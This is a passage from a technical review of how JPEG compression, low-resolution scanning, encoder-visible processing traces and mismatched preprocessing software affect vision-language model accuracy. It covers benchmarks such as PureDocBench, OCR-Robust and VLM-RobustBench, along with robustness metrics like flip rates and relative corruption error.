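The study's data make this doubtful. The images were clean computer renderings on plain backgrounds, so there was little noise to remove, and mild JPEG compression would more likely add faint ripples around the letters. The starting score of 53.5 is also suspiciously low. In the study's main run, GPT-5.2 scored 59.9 per cent on uncompressed images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56.8 to 62.9, which includes the 61.8 but not the starting score. A footnote attributes differences between the runs to variability in the models' online services.

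The gain falls to 1.9 points when measured against the main run, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Repeating both conditions several times would show whether the gain is real, but the current result is no reason to compress images before sending them.

### Why other studies find little harm

Several studies report that VLMs tolerate JPEG well. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compressed the images in MME, a set of yes-or-no questions on 14 topics, and counted how many answers changed. It set the quality for each model based on how much compression it took before the model reported a difference from the original.

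| Model | JPEG quality | Answers changed, lowest to highest topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 2.5% to 25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 0% to 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 0% to 32.6% |

Differences in JPEG quality explain much of the apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who tested nothing above quality 6. The two commercial models gave the same answers at quality 57 and 60, where most fine patterns in a photograph survive. The InternVL result is odd because at quality 60 the model changed its answers on only two topics, by 2.7 and 5.3 per cent. A five-point difference in quality seems too small to explain the jump to 25 per cent, so the model's answers may have been unstable.

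The effect of compression also depends on the type of question. Under similarly extreme JPEG compression, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed only 7.5 per cent of its answers about text in Chen and colleagues' MME test, but lost a third of the available points on OCRBench. Each MME question includes a suggested answer for the model to confirm or reject, and a blurred word shape may be enough for that. On OCRBench the model must produce the text itself, so a single unclear character can make the answer wrong.

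JPEG compression also tends to reduce accuracy less on questions about larger features. Between the mildest and harshest JPEG levels in Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen-Chat-7B's score for recognising types of scene fell by 11 per cent. Its scores for celebrities and landmarks, which often depend on smaller details, fell by 32 and 38 per cent.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 49 kinds of image distortion. Scores often held up well under severe compression, while some resampling and geometric distortions lowered them by up to 34 points. One of the two tests used, MMMU-Pro, could hardly have revealed much damage, because Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5 per cent on it with the images and 24.4 per cent without them. The other, MMBench, depends on the images but mostly covers general perception and reasoning rather than transcription of small print.

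The harshest compression can matter even when average accuracy looks stable. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) describes three small model set-ups as nearly insensitive to JPEG, yet at the most severe level a model with 7 billion parameters was 13 percentage points more accurate than one with 2 billion. Mild compression can also matter when scores are close, since *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) warns that it can change leaderboard positions.

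JPEG compression at quality 60 or above seems unlikely to change a model's answer to a question about the main subject of a photograph. Images with small text, thin lines or coloured labels are better sent as PNG. PNG may also save space for plain images. When Chen and colleagues converted simple black-and-white pictures of text to JPEG at quality 60, the files grew by about 0.66 bits per pixel.

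## Low-resolution and recompressed document scans

A scanned invoice can suffer most of the damage described so far before it reaches a model. The scanner samples the paper at a limited resolution, software may remove the colour and compress the scan, and another program later turns the stored page back into an image. The meaning of an invoice, bank statement or prescription also depends on single digits and thin marks, which are easy to lose.

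### From paper to page image

A PDF exported from a word processor contains the text as characters, so software can read it exactly and draw it at any size. A scanned PDF contains a picture of each page. Some scanning programs also use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the pictured text into characters, which they add as an invisible layer. Without that layer, the picture is the only record of the text.

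At 72 dots per inch (dpi), one pixel covers one point, so 10-point type is only 10 pixels high. Smaller marks fade more easily. In 10-point type, a decimal point is roughly 1 point wide, and a table line is often half a point thick. A mark less than two pixels wide may not completely fill any pixel, in which case the scan mixes its black with the white of the paper. The table shows the value of the darkest pixel (0 is black, 255 white) when the mark is in the worst position relative to the pixel grid.

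| Scan | Height of 10-point type | Decimal point | Table line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dpi | 41.7 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 150 dpi | 20.8 pixels | 0 | 122 |
| 100 dpi | 13.9 pixels | 132 | 167 |
| 72 dpi | 10 pixels | 191 | 191 |

These values assume perfect optics, and a real scanner adds some blur.

Many scans are greyscale, so they record brightness but not colour. If a set of accounts prints losses in red without a minus sign, a greyscale scan makes them look like positive numbers.

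Fax machines and some archive scanners go further and make every pixel either black or white. With a cut-off at 128, the values 132, 167 and 191 in the table all become white, so at 100 dpi a decimal point can vanish and turn 1.50 into 150. Minus signs and table lines are about equally thin and can disappear in the same way. A missing table line leaves the numbers intact but makes it harder to tell which column they belong to. The conversion can also turn grey gaps black, which closes the opening in a 6 and makes it look like an 8.

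The scanning software then compresses the picture and stores it in the PDF, often as a JPEG. At 72 dpi, a 10-point letter is barely taller than one of JPEG's 8-pixel blocks. Finally, another program renders the page, or draws it as an image for the model. If it renders below the stored resolution, the page loses more detail.

### Clean documents turned into poor scans

Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, tested such a chain after their system failed in a competition. Each task gave the system a PDF and a question, and required it to calculate a numerical answer from one passage and identify that passage by its printed label, such as "b06". It got both right in 85.3 per cent of validation tasks but only 13.58 per cent of the final test, where it ranked 149th of 163 teams. The validation documents were clean PDFs, while the test documents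 were low-resolution page images with a diagonal "TESTING COPY" watermark. The team had checked the files for duplicates and corruption but had not looked at the pages.

To reproduce the failure, the researchers rendered the validation documents as 72-dpi greyscale images, added a similar stamp and a page header, and saved them as JPEGs at quality 55. They then compared Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, with a 7-billion-parameter VLM for transcribing the pages. In both cases, a separate language model worked out the answer from the transcription.

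| Documents and reader | Right answer | Right answer and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean PDFs, text extracted directly | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Simulated scans, Tesseract | 24.4% | 0% |
| Simulated scans, VLM | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Competition scans, Tesseract | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Competition scans, VLM | 17.6% | 13.6% |

On the simulated scans, the VLM's transcriptions led to about 15 fewer correct results out of 217 than the clean text. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of four to five points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't include VLM transcriptions of sharp, unstamped pages, so any loss from transcribing images at all can't be separated from loss due to the resolution, the compression or the stamp.

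Tesseract's score of zero understates how much it could read, since the text it extracted still led to the right answer in about a quarter of tasks. It misread every passage label, turning "b06:" into strings such as "0%:" that matched nothing in the answer key.

### Why the competition scans were harder

The simulation was too mild to match the competition scans. Bondarenko and Nikitin used the share of common words, such as "the", in Tesseract's output as a rough measure of legibility. The typical share was 34.9 per cent for the clean documents, 23.7 per cent for the simulated scans and 15.3 per cent for the competition scans. The competition documents were also longer, at eight pages each, and had four times as many passages to choose from.

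The labels also mattered, because those in the validation documents followed a simple pattern that let the VLM infer a blurred "b06" from context, whereas the competition used arbitrary codes that could not be inferred this way. The VLM's perfect score on the simulated labels may therefore partly reflect successful guessing, which would not help with an account number.

On some nearly empty pages, the VLM transcribed the watermark over and over until it reached its output limit. The team had a larger model re-read 38 damaged pages, but this changed only nine answers and did not improve the score.

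The best team got 85 per cent of the tasks right from the same scans, and 22 teams shared a score of 67.46 per cent, so the pages were evidently readable enough for a better system. Bondarenko and Nikitin did not test stronger document readers, so their result is weak evidence about the best current models. It does show that an unexpected type of scan can ruin a system that works well on clean files.

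### PureDocBench

PureDocBench, a benchmark introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), compares clean and damaged versions of the same pages on a larger scale. Its creators generated 1,475 pages, including invoices, contracts and medical records, and prepared three images of each:

- The clean version is a sharp rendering of the page.
- The digital version has simulated damage of one of ten types, such as fax conversion, repeated photocopying, heavy compression or uneven lighting.
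- The real version is a photograph of a print, photocopy or screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media.

Models have to transcribe the page, including its formulas and tables. The overall score is the average of three scores out of 100:

Overall = [100 × (1 − text error) + formula score + table score] / 3

Text error is the number of character edits needed to correct the transcription, scaled from 0 to 1. On clean pages, GPT-5.6 Sol has a text error of 0.354, a formula score of 74.96 and a table score of 82.87. Its average is about 74.15, with the text error converted to a score of 64.6 out of 100.

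| Model | Clean | Digital | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR (specialised) | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 |
| Average of 58 models | 68.82 | 65.48 | 57.21 |

Simulated damage lowered scores by 3.34 points on average, and real damage lowered them by 11.61. General VLMs lost less than specialised document readers. TeleOCR was the best model on clean pages but fell behind four of the general models in the table on pages with real damage. Unlike the others, Claude Opus 5 did worse on pages with simulated damage than on those with real damage. One type of simulated damage or a batch of failed outputs might explain this.

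The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model with only 0.8 billion parameters that scored higher on PureDocBench than the models its developers compared it with.

The digital versions use only moderate settings and include lighting and bending, which normally come from cameras, while the real ones include compressed screenshots. The gap between 3.34 and 11.61 therefore does not show that software damage is milder than camera damage. Human reviewers also found 83 real images that they could not read reliably, mainly long pages squeezed into one picture. For the 51 models rechecked without these images, scores on the real set rose by an average of 2.32 points, so about a fifth of the loss on real images may come from text that people cannot read reliably.

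Camera damage is also easier to repair in one respect, because a bent page still contains its letters and software can straighten it. Straightening cannot restore a decimal point missing from a scan. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DocPTBench* that photographing documents, or simulating this, reduced accuracy by an average of 18 per cent for general models and 25 per cent for specialised ones. Straightening the pages recovered much of the loss. For example, PaddleOCR-VL's error on English pages rose from 10.5 to 37.5 per cent, then fell to 15.9 per cent after straightening.

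In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 7,093 samples for ten factors, including image quality and how the page was captured, to estimate the effect of one factor while controlling for the others. Even the strongest of the 17 models they tested did noticeably worse on visually degraded pages.

### How figures change

PureDocBench's published examples show what these scores can hide:

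| Page | Printed | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean shipping document | USD 426,370.00 | USD 420,370.00 |
| Clean software log | 30,000 ms | 300,000 ms |
| Dashboard with simulated uneven lighting | +11% | 112% |
| Photographed or shared news page | 42% | 43% |
| Compressed screenshot of prices | $99–499 | $39–$99 |

In the last three cases, the same model read the clean version correctly, which suggests that the damage contributed to the error. The first two errors occurred on sharp pages, so a wrong digit in a transcription does not prove that the scan was bad, and a better scan will not prevent every error.

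Such mistakes barely change the overall score. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit lowers the text score by 0.05 points and the overall score by less than 0.02. Counting how many amounts a model gets exactly right is a better test of whether it can process invoices.

### Charts and tables

Distortion affects some kinds of page more than others. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, a test of 18 systems on 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning. One part covers documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, and the other covers charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The test distorts each image in five ways (two types of blur, warping, snow and a shift between the colour layers), each at three strengths.

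Their measure of worst-case retention is:

WCR = lowest accuracy under any distortion / accuracy on clean images

The average was 0.826 for the document part and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers apart by 3 to 5 pixels, was one of the main causes of the difference. At full strength, it made several models lose more than 40 per cent of their accuracy on charts and tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reading such images depends more on fine visual cues. A bar in a chart may be useless if its label is blurred, whereas a sentence can often be understood even when one word is blurred.

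The study also found that high accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness. On charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.18 per cent on clean images and had a WCR of 0.624, so its accuracy fell to about 49 per cent at worst. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower on clean images, at 71.52 per cent, but never fell below about 62 per cent.

On the document part, however, systems with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, with a correlation of about 0.7 between clean accuracy and WCR across the 18 systems. For charts, tables and diagrams, the correlation is close to zero, or about 0.3 without one outlying system. A buyer could therefore give some weight to clean scores for letters and receipts, but would still need to test charts and tables separately.

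OCR-Robust does not test scanning or compression, so its figures do not apply directly to scans. The closest evidence comes from a trial of 18 candidate distortions on six models. Pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again, was the most harmful, reducing accuracy by an average of 46 per cent. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of the final test because it made letters unrecognisable even at moderate strength.

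They also combined distortions in a small experiment with GPT-5.1 on the document part. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.66 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. For other pairs, the drop was equal to or smaller than the sum. Since scans usually have several faults at once, tests of one fault at a time may underestimate the damage.

### Plausible text in place of unreadable text

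A VLM writes a transcription one token at a time, based on both the image and the text it has already written. When the image provides little information, the preceding text has more influence. This often helps, because the model can infer a smudged word in a familiar phrase from context. Context is less useful for an amount, since an invoice for 1,240 euros is as plausible as one for 1,840.

Conventional OCR relies less on context than VLMs do, and its errors are often easier to see. For example, a person or a simple program can reject "0%:" as a passage label. Bondarenko and Nikitin used Tesseract in their first attempt and VLM transcription with repairs in their last. Between the two, the share of tasks with a label that did not exist in the document fell from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent. Yet more than 86 per cent of the last attempt's results were still wrong, so a check for invalid labels would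 have missed most of the errors. Conventional OCR can also make errors that leave no visible sign, such as turning a 3 into an 8.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested VLMs and conventional OCR programs on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The pages are black-and-white scans of microfilm, many of them badly degraded. The best VLM, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, got a median of 1.72 per cent of characters wrong per page, compared with 5.74 per cent for DocTR, the best conventional program. But Qwen occasionally failed badly, which raised its mean error rate to 11.17 per cent, slightly above DocTR's 10.23 per cent. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same characters, often after a long row of dots.

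Where the researchers could choose the prompt, they told the models to mark unreadable passages and not to invent missing text. Most of the VLMs they compared on one unreadable area still produced plausible words. These words differed between models, which suggests that the models predicted them rather than reading them from faint traces in the image.

VLMs added names even to lists that were clearly legible, so poor image quality was not the only cause of errors. They also replaced the names of people and countries with others that fitted the sentence, and corrected some of the original spelling mistakes but not others. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, an invented name could do more harm than a line of obvious nonsense.

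Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not report how often they occur. The KIE-HVQA benchmark, from *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), is designed to measure this. It contains identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated damage, and marks which parts of the text remain reliable, so researchers can check whether a model answers from legible text or makes something up. Ordinary accuracy scores count an invented amount and an admission that the text is unreadable as equally wrong.

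Prompts alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. OvisOCR3's standard prompts for plain transcription tell the model not to correct or complete the text, but the Uruguayan results show that other models can fail to follow similar instructions.

Comparing independent readings is more promising. If two different models give conflicting readings of a figure, someone can check the original, although agreement does not prove that both are right. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining conventional OCR with VLMs, because the two seem to fail in different places. They also propose using the probabilities a model assigns to its own words to flag text it may have invented. They have not tested either idea.

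Some documents include information that can be used to catch misreadings. The shipping document in the table above also gave its total in words, and the model that misread the digits copied the words correctly. Comparing the two would have exposed the error. Adding up the items on an invoice can expose errors in the same way.

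## Traces of processing that image encoders pick up

Some processing changes an image too slightly for people to notice, unlike most of the damage described so far, which is visible to anyone who looks closely. A photo saved as a JPEG at quality 85 looks the same as one saved at 95, but many of its pixel values differ slightly, and a vision encoder can pick up the pattern. Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed the reverse case, in which resizing erased a difference that people could see.

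Such traces are in the pixels, so they reach the model even if someone deletes the EXIF data or the provider discards all metadata. A trace that changes the answer is a spurious input, meaning pixel content that affects the answer although a viewer would not see it or would think it irrelevant.

### Reading an image's history from an encoder

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested how much the outputs of 47 encoders reveal about how an image was processed. They took photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by the object shown, and processed each in a randomly chosen way. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's output, a single list of numbers for the whole image. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so it works only if the information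 is easy to extract.

| Processing | Variants | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or halved colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Resampling filter | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25% |

The encoders came from three families. Contrastive vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match pictures with captions. Many VLMs use an encoder of this kind, including LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) and PaliGemma (SigLIP). Supervised encoders learn to name the object in a photo. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, learn without captions or labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same picture.

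Contrastive encoders carried the strongest traces. With the best of them, the classifier was right about JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80 per cent of the time. It also scored highly with some supervised encoders, and generally scored lowest with self-supervised ones. The resampling filter was the hardest to identify.

Strong sharpening is often noticeable, and halving an image's size removes detail. The JPEG result is more striking because the six variants look nearly alike and the traces survived the encoder's own preprocessing, which typically resizes and crops the image.

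Cameras also leave traces that image encoders can pick up. The researchers repeated the test on Flickr photos, blanking out the central 95 per cent of each to limit clues from the subject. With every contrastive encoder, the classifier identified the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing.

### When compression matches the wrong objects

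To find out whether the traces do harm, the team used the encoders to recognise objects. They chose a label for each test image based on the ten labelled images with the most similar encoder outputs.

Suppose the test image shows a terrier and has a JPEG quality of 75. In the correlated version of the experiment, all the labelled terriers also have quality 75, and all other images have quality 95. In the anti-correlated version, the terriers have quality 95 and all other images have quality 75. An encoder that recorded only the content would give the same result in both versions.

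Ramos and colleagues give an example from a contrastive encoder that was among the most affected. When all the images had the same compression, four of one image's ten nearest neighbours showed the right kind of object. This rose to eight when compression was correlated with the kind of object and fell to two when it was anti-correlated. Over the whole test, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the resampling filter hardly mattered. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

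The effect can be much smaller than in that example. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by the same group, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured it for ResNet-50, an older supervised network with a normal accuracy of 78.2 per cent. Accuracy differed between the correlated and anti-correlated versions by 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing.

Both versions are also deliberately extreme. When the researchers assigned the processing at random, or gave all the labelled images a different variant from the test image, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. So the harm seems small in ordinary mixed collections, even with sensitive encoders.

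A more natural test, using cameras, showed a larger effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photo of each pair to search for the other. One encoder almost always found the right photo, but its success rate fell below 85 per cent when the wrong photos came from the same type of camera as the query. Old and new cameras can also differ visibly in colour and sharpness, so invisible traces may not be the only cause.

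### How a shortcut arises

Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it give the right answer. If one class of images comes from a single source, signs of that source can be as useful for identifying the class as the content of the images.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that the real and generated images in GenImage, a collection for training detectors of AI-generated images, were compressed differently. The real photos were JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated images were uncompressed PNGs. A detector could therefore score well by recognising compression.

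To check this, the researchers trained a detector on GenImage's real photos and images from the generator Midjourney. They then tested it on real photos from another collection, which were originally uncompressed:

| Version of the real photos | Recognised as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Compression adds no evidence that a photo is real, so the detector must have been using the compression itself. The same shortcut often led detectors to classify generated images as real after compression.

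Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality and similar dimensions. Average accuracy across the collection's generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent, even though the detectors were trained on less than a quarter as many images. The researchers also compressed any PNG test images at quality 96, because the detectors had not been trained on uncompressed images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) similarly compresses GenImage's generated images to roughly the quality of the real ones.

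A company could create the same problem when fine-tuning a VLM to spot forged receipts. If the genuine receipts were phone photos in JPEG format and the forgeries were PNG files from an editing program, the model might learn to label images without JPEG artifacts as forgeries. It would then reject a genuine receipt that a customer had sent as a PNG.

Larger collections contain weaker links of this kind. In LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographers tended to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between JPEG settings and the object shown was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

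The researchers tested whether such links make an encoder sensitive to traces of processing. They assigned one of 22 JPEG variants to each object class in ImageNet, then trained networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how many images had their class's variant. The stronger the link, the more easily a classifier could identify the JPEG variant from the network's output, and the more the variant interfered with object recognition. Traces of resizing and camera brand also became easier to identify, although the researchers had not linked these to the object classes.

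In a similar experiment with camera settings, which used CLIP's training method on parts of LAION, interference was also greater where the link was stronger, so shortcuts are a plausible cause of the traces in CLIP itself. But weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, so a model can have this sensitivity without performing much worse.

### What augmentation changes

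Self-supervised training usually involves heavy augmentation, such as random cropping, blurring and recolouring, and the network learns to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. This discourages it from relying on small pixel differences. CLIP-style training normally uses much less augmentation.

To test this explanation, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. These augmentations greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on object recognition, but reduced camera traces less consistently. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, however, because SigLIP was trained without heavy augmentation, yet it carries weaker JPEG traces than some other contrastive encoders.

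Stojnić and colleagues tried augmentation on ResNet-50, along with a correction for encoders that are already trained. The correction adds a layer that adjusts the encoder's output until a classifier can no longer easily identify the JPEG variant, while keeping the output close to the original. The last two columns of the table show the gap in percentage points between the correlated and anti-correlated versions.

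| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on objects | JPEG variant identified | Gap, JPEG | Gap, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| More augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Extra layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Using both remedies lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 points, although the abstract describes them as reducing sensitivity without sacrificing performance. The extra layer left accuracy unchanged or slightly improved it on the larger encoders tested. Reducing the traces can also help with unfamiliar images. With more augmentation, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of objects rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent.

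These tests measured object recognition, which rarely depends on small print. A VLM also has to read footnotes and tell a red bar from a green one in a chart. Training its encoder to ignore blur and colour could make it worse at both, so developers would need to test how well the model reads text and charts before adopting this remedy.

### Different software in training and use

A model can also lose accuracy without any shortcut, because the software that prepares its images differs from the software used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) measured this effect in more than 20 models that classify images, find objects or outline them.

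Besides resizing, the study covers two less obvious differences. JPEG decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file, because some use a faster, less exact calculation to turn coefficients back into pixels. Some specialised chips also decode images into a video format that stores colour at lower resolution, and converting this to RGB gives slightly different colours from decoding straight to RGB.

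The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four image classifiers lost when one step differed from training. MCUNet is a tiny network for microcontrollers, and ViT-Base has the same general design as many VLM encoders.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Decoder, average | Resizing, average | Resizing, worst | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
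| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

Most of these losses are below one point, and larger models within a family tended to lose less. But the losses can add up, and together with differences in how the software ran the network, they lowered ResNet-50's score by 3.95 points. The effect also depends on the task. For an object detector, changing the decoder had almost no effect, but the worst change of resizing method lowered the score from 37.4 to 34.2.

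Training on a mixture of resizing methods largely prevented the drop in scores caused by switching methods after training. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear filter scored 76.6 per cent with that filter, 75.3 per cent with OpenCV's bilinear filter and 72.1 per cent with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. When the training software chose the resizing method at random, the network scored between 75.8 and 76.4 per cent with all six methods tested. General techniques for making models robust worked less well, and some made the drop larger.

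No published study appears to measure how much performance a current VLM loses when only the image decoder or colour conversion changes. For resizing, the closest evidence is Anthropic's internal test, in which several common methods gave identical click accuracy.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of other firms running its models. Many odd benchmark results came from incorrect text-generation settings, unrelated to images. The company now offers tests that other firms can run, including a five-minute check on OCRBench, where its own service scores 91.0, and a check of image preprocessing on MMMU Pro Vision, where it scores 78.8. A much lower score would reveal a fault but not which step caused it. The article doesn't report how much accuracy any firm lost through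 image preprocessing.

### From the encoder to the answer

A trace that a classifier can detect in an encoder's output may not affect a VLM's answer. The classifier is trained specifically to find the trace, whereas the VLM's language model is trained to answer questions and may never use it.

VLMs also leave other information unused. According to *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a simple statistical model could recover a surface's slant almost perfectly from the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, yet VLMs fail when asked to judge slant. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that some other perceptual failures also arise in the language model, even though the encoder's output is adequate.

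The object-recognition test used by Ramos and colleagues is also a poor model of a VLM. It compares whole encoder outputs by a fixed rule, whereas the later layers of a VLM can learn to ignore the part of the output that reflects compression. Similarly, in a normally trained ResNet-50, traces of JPEG compression are easiest to detect in the middle layers and become harder to detect in later ones.

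Tests suggest that the effect on VLM answers is often small. In Chen and colleagues' test, none of GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers changed at JPEG quality 60, which is stronger compression than any setting in the encoder study. This does not rule out an effect on harder questions, where the model's top answers are almost equally likely and a slight change could alter which one it gives.

A more direct test would put the correction layer from *Invisible Shortcuts* into a VLM and check whether its answers then changed less between JPEG variants. LLaVA-1.5 would suit this test because its encoder is a version of CLIP. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

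## How sensitivity to preprocessing is measured

Researchers test whether preprocessing affects a model's answers by asking the same questions about the original and an altered version of each image. They then summarise the difference in the answers and decide whether it could be due to chance. Studies do both in different ways, which partly explains why some describe VLMs as robust and others as fragile.

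### Accuracy drops and flips

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, or accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones. It is a net figure. An alteration can turn right answers wrong (harmful flips) and wrong answers right (helpful flips), and the drop is the difference between the two:

drop = harmful flips − helpful flips

The correctness-flip rate adds the two instead. In this invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from the original images:

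| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | New accuracy | Drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0 points | 2% |
| Resizing | 12 | 12 | 80% | 0 points | 24% |
| Blur | 12 | 2 | 70% | 10 points | 14% |

Resizing changed the outcome of nearly a quarter of the questions, even though it affected overall accuracy as little as compression did. Someone processing invoices would get the same number right with either version, but some of the errors would be on different invoices.

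The same thing happens on a smaller scale in real tests. In VLM-RobustBench, a benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the accuracy of three Qwen3-VL models by an average of 0.31 percentage points. But 1.4 per cent of their answers went from right to wrong, so about 1.1 per cent must have gone from wrong to right. In total, about 2.5 per cent of answers flipped, roughly eight times the drop in accuracy.

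Flip rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. For Qwen3-VL-8B on enlarged images, the study gives a harmful-flip rate of 36.3 per cent in one place and 32.4 per cent in another. The first figure is probably a share of the questions the model originally got right, about 90 per cent of the total, and the second is a share of all questions.

### Worst cases and severe failures

An average over many alterations can hide a few that do great damage. The worst-case drop, which is the largest drop in performance from any alteration tested, is useful to someone who can't predict how their images will be altered. But it tends to exaggerate the damage, because the largest of many uncertain results is often partly due to chance.

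Saxena and colleagues also report a severe-failure rate, the share of alterations that lower accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. InternVL3.5-4B scored 86.3 per cent on MMBench, so a severe failure was a drop of more than 8.63 percentage points. Of the 133 alterations, 13 (9.8 per cent) caused a drop that large.

The threshold for a severe failure is lower on harder tests. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.0 per cent on MMMU-Pro, so a drop of more than 3.3 points counted as severe. By this measure, 27.1 per cent of alterations caused severe failures, although none lowered the score by as much as 10 points.

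The measures can rank models differently, as these results from MMBench show:

| Model | Original accuracy | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 points | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 points | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 points | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 points | 9.8% |

Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop, but InternVL3.5-4B had more than twice as many severe failures.

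### What the image contributes

As mentioned earlier, a test like MMMU-Pro can make a model look robust because the model can answer many of the questions without the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore measure visual gain (VG), the accuracy that the images add, and divide the drop by it to get the relative corruption error (RCE):

VG = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

RCE = drop / VG × 100%

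If a model scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without them, a 10-point drop is half of what the images contributed. An RCE above 100 per cent means the model does worse with the altered image than with no image.

The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. For the same loss, a smaller visual gain gives a higher RCE. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B lost up to 26.3 points of its 48.2-point visual gain, an RCE of 55 per cent. On MMMU-Pro it lost at most 7.4 points, but its visual gain was only 7.1, so its RCE was 104 per cent.

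The researchers call alterations with an RCE above 100 per cent "truly adversarial". That is too strong, because the alteration here seems to have removed only one more right answer than the images had added. The paper reports an MMMU-Pro sample of 532 questions, but no whole number of right answers out of 532 gives the model's reported score of 31.5 per cent. The published scores fit 324 questions, which would mean the images added 23 right answers and the alteration removed 24. The MMBench scores similarly fit 853 questions, not the stated 869. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

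### Separating an effect from chance

A matched control resembles the main comparison in everything except the suspected cause. Lin and colleagues' one-pixel changes that did not switch the configuration are an example. When testing JPEG compression, a researcher could create a control by decoding each JPEG and saving the result as a PNG. Both files then contain the same pixels, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from how the service handles the two formats, not from compression damage.

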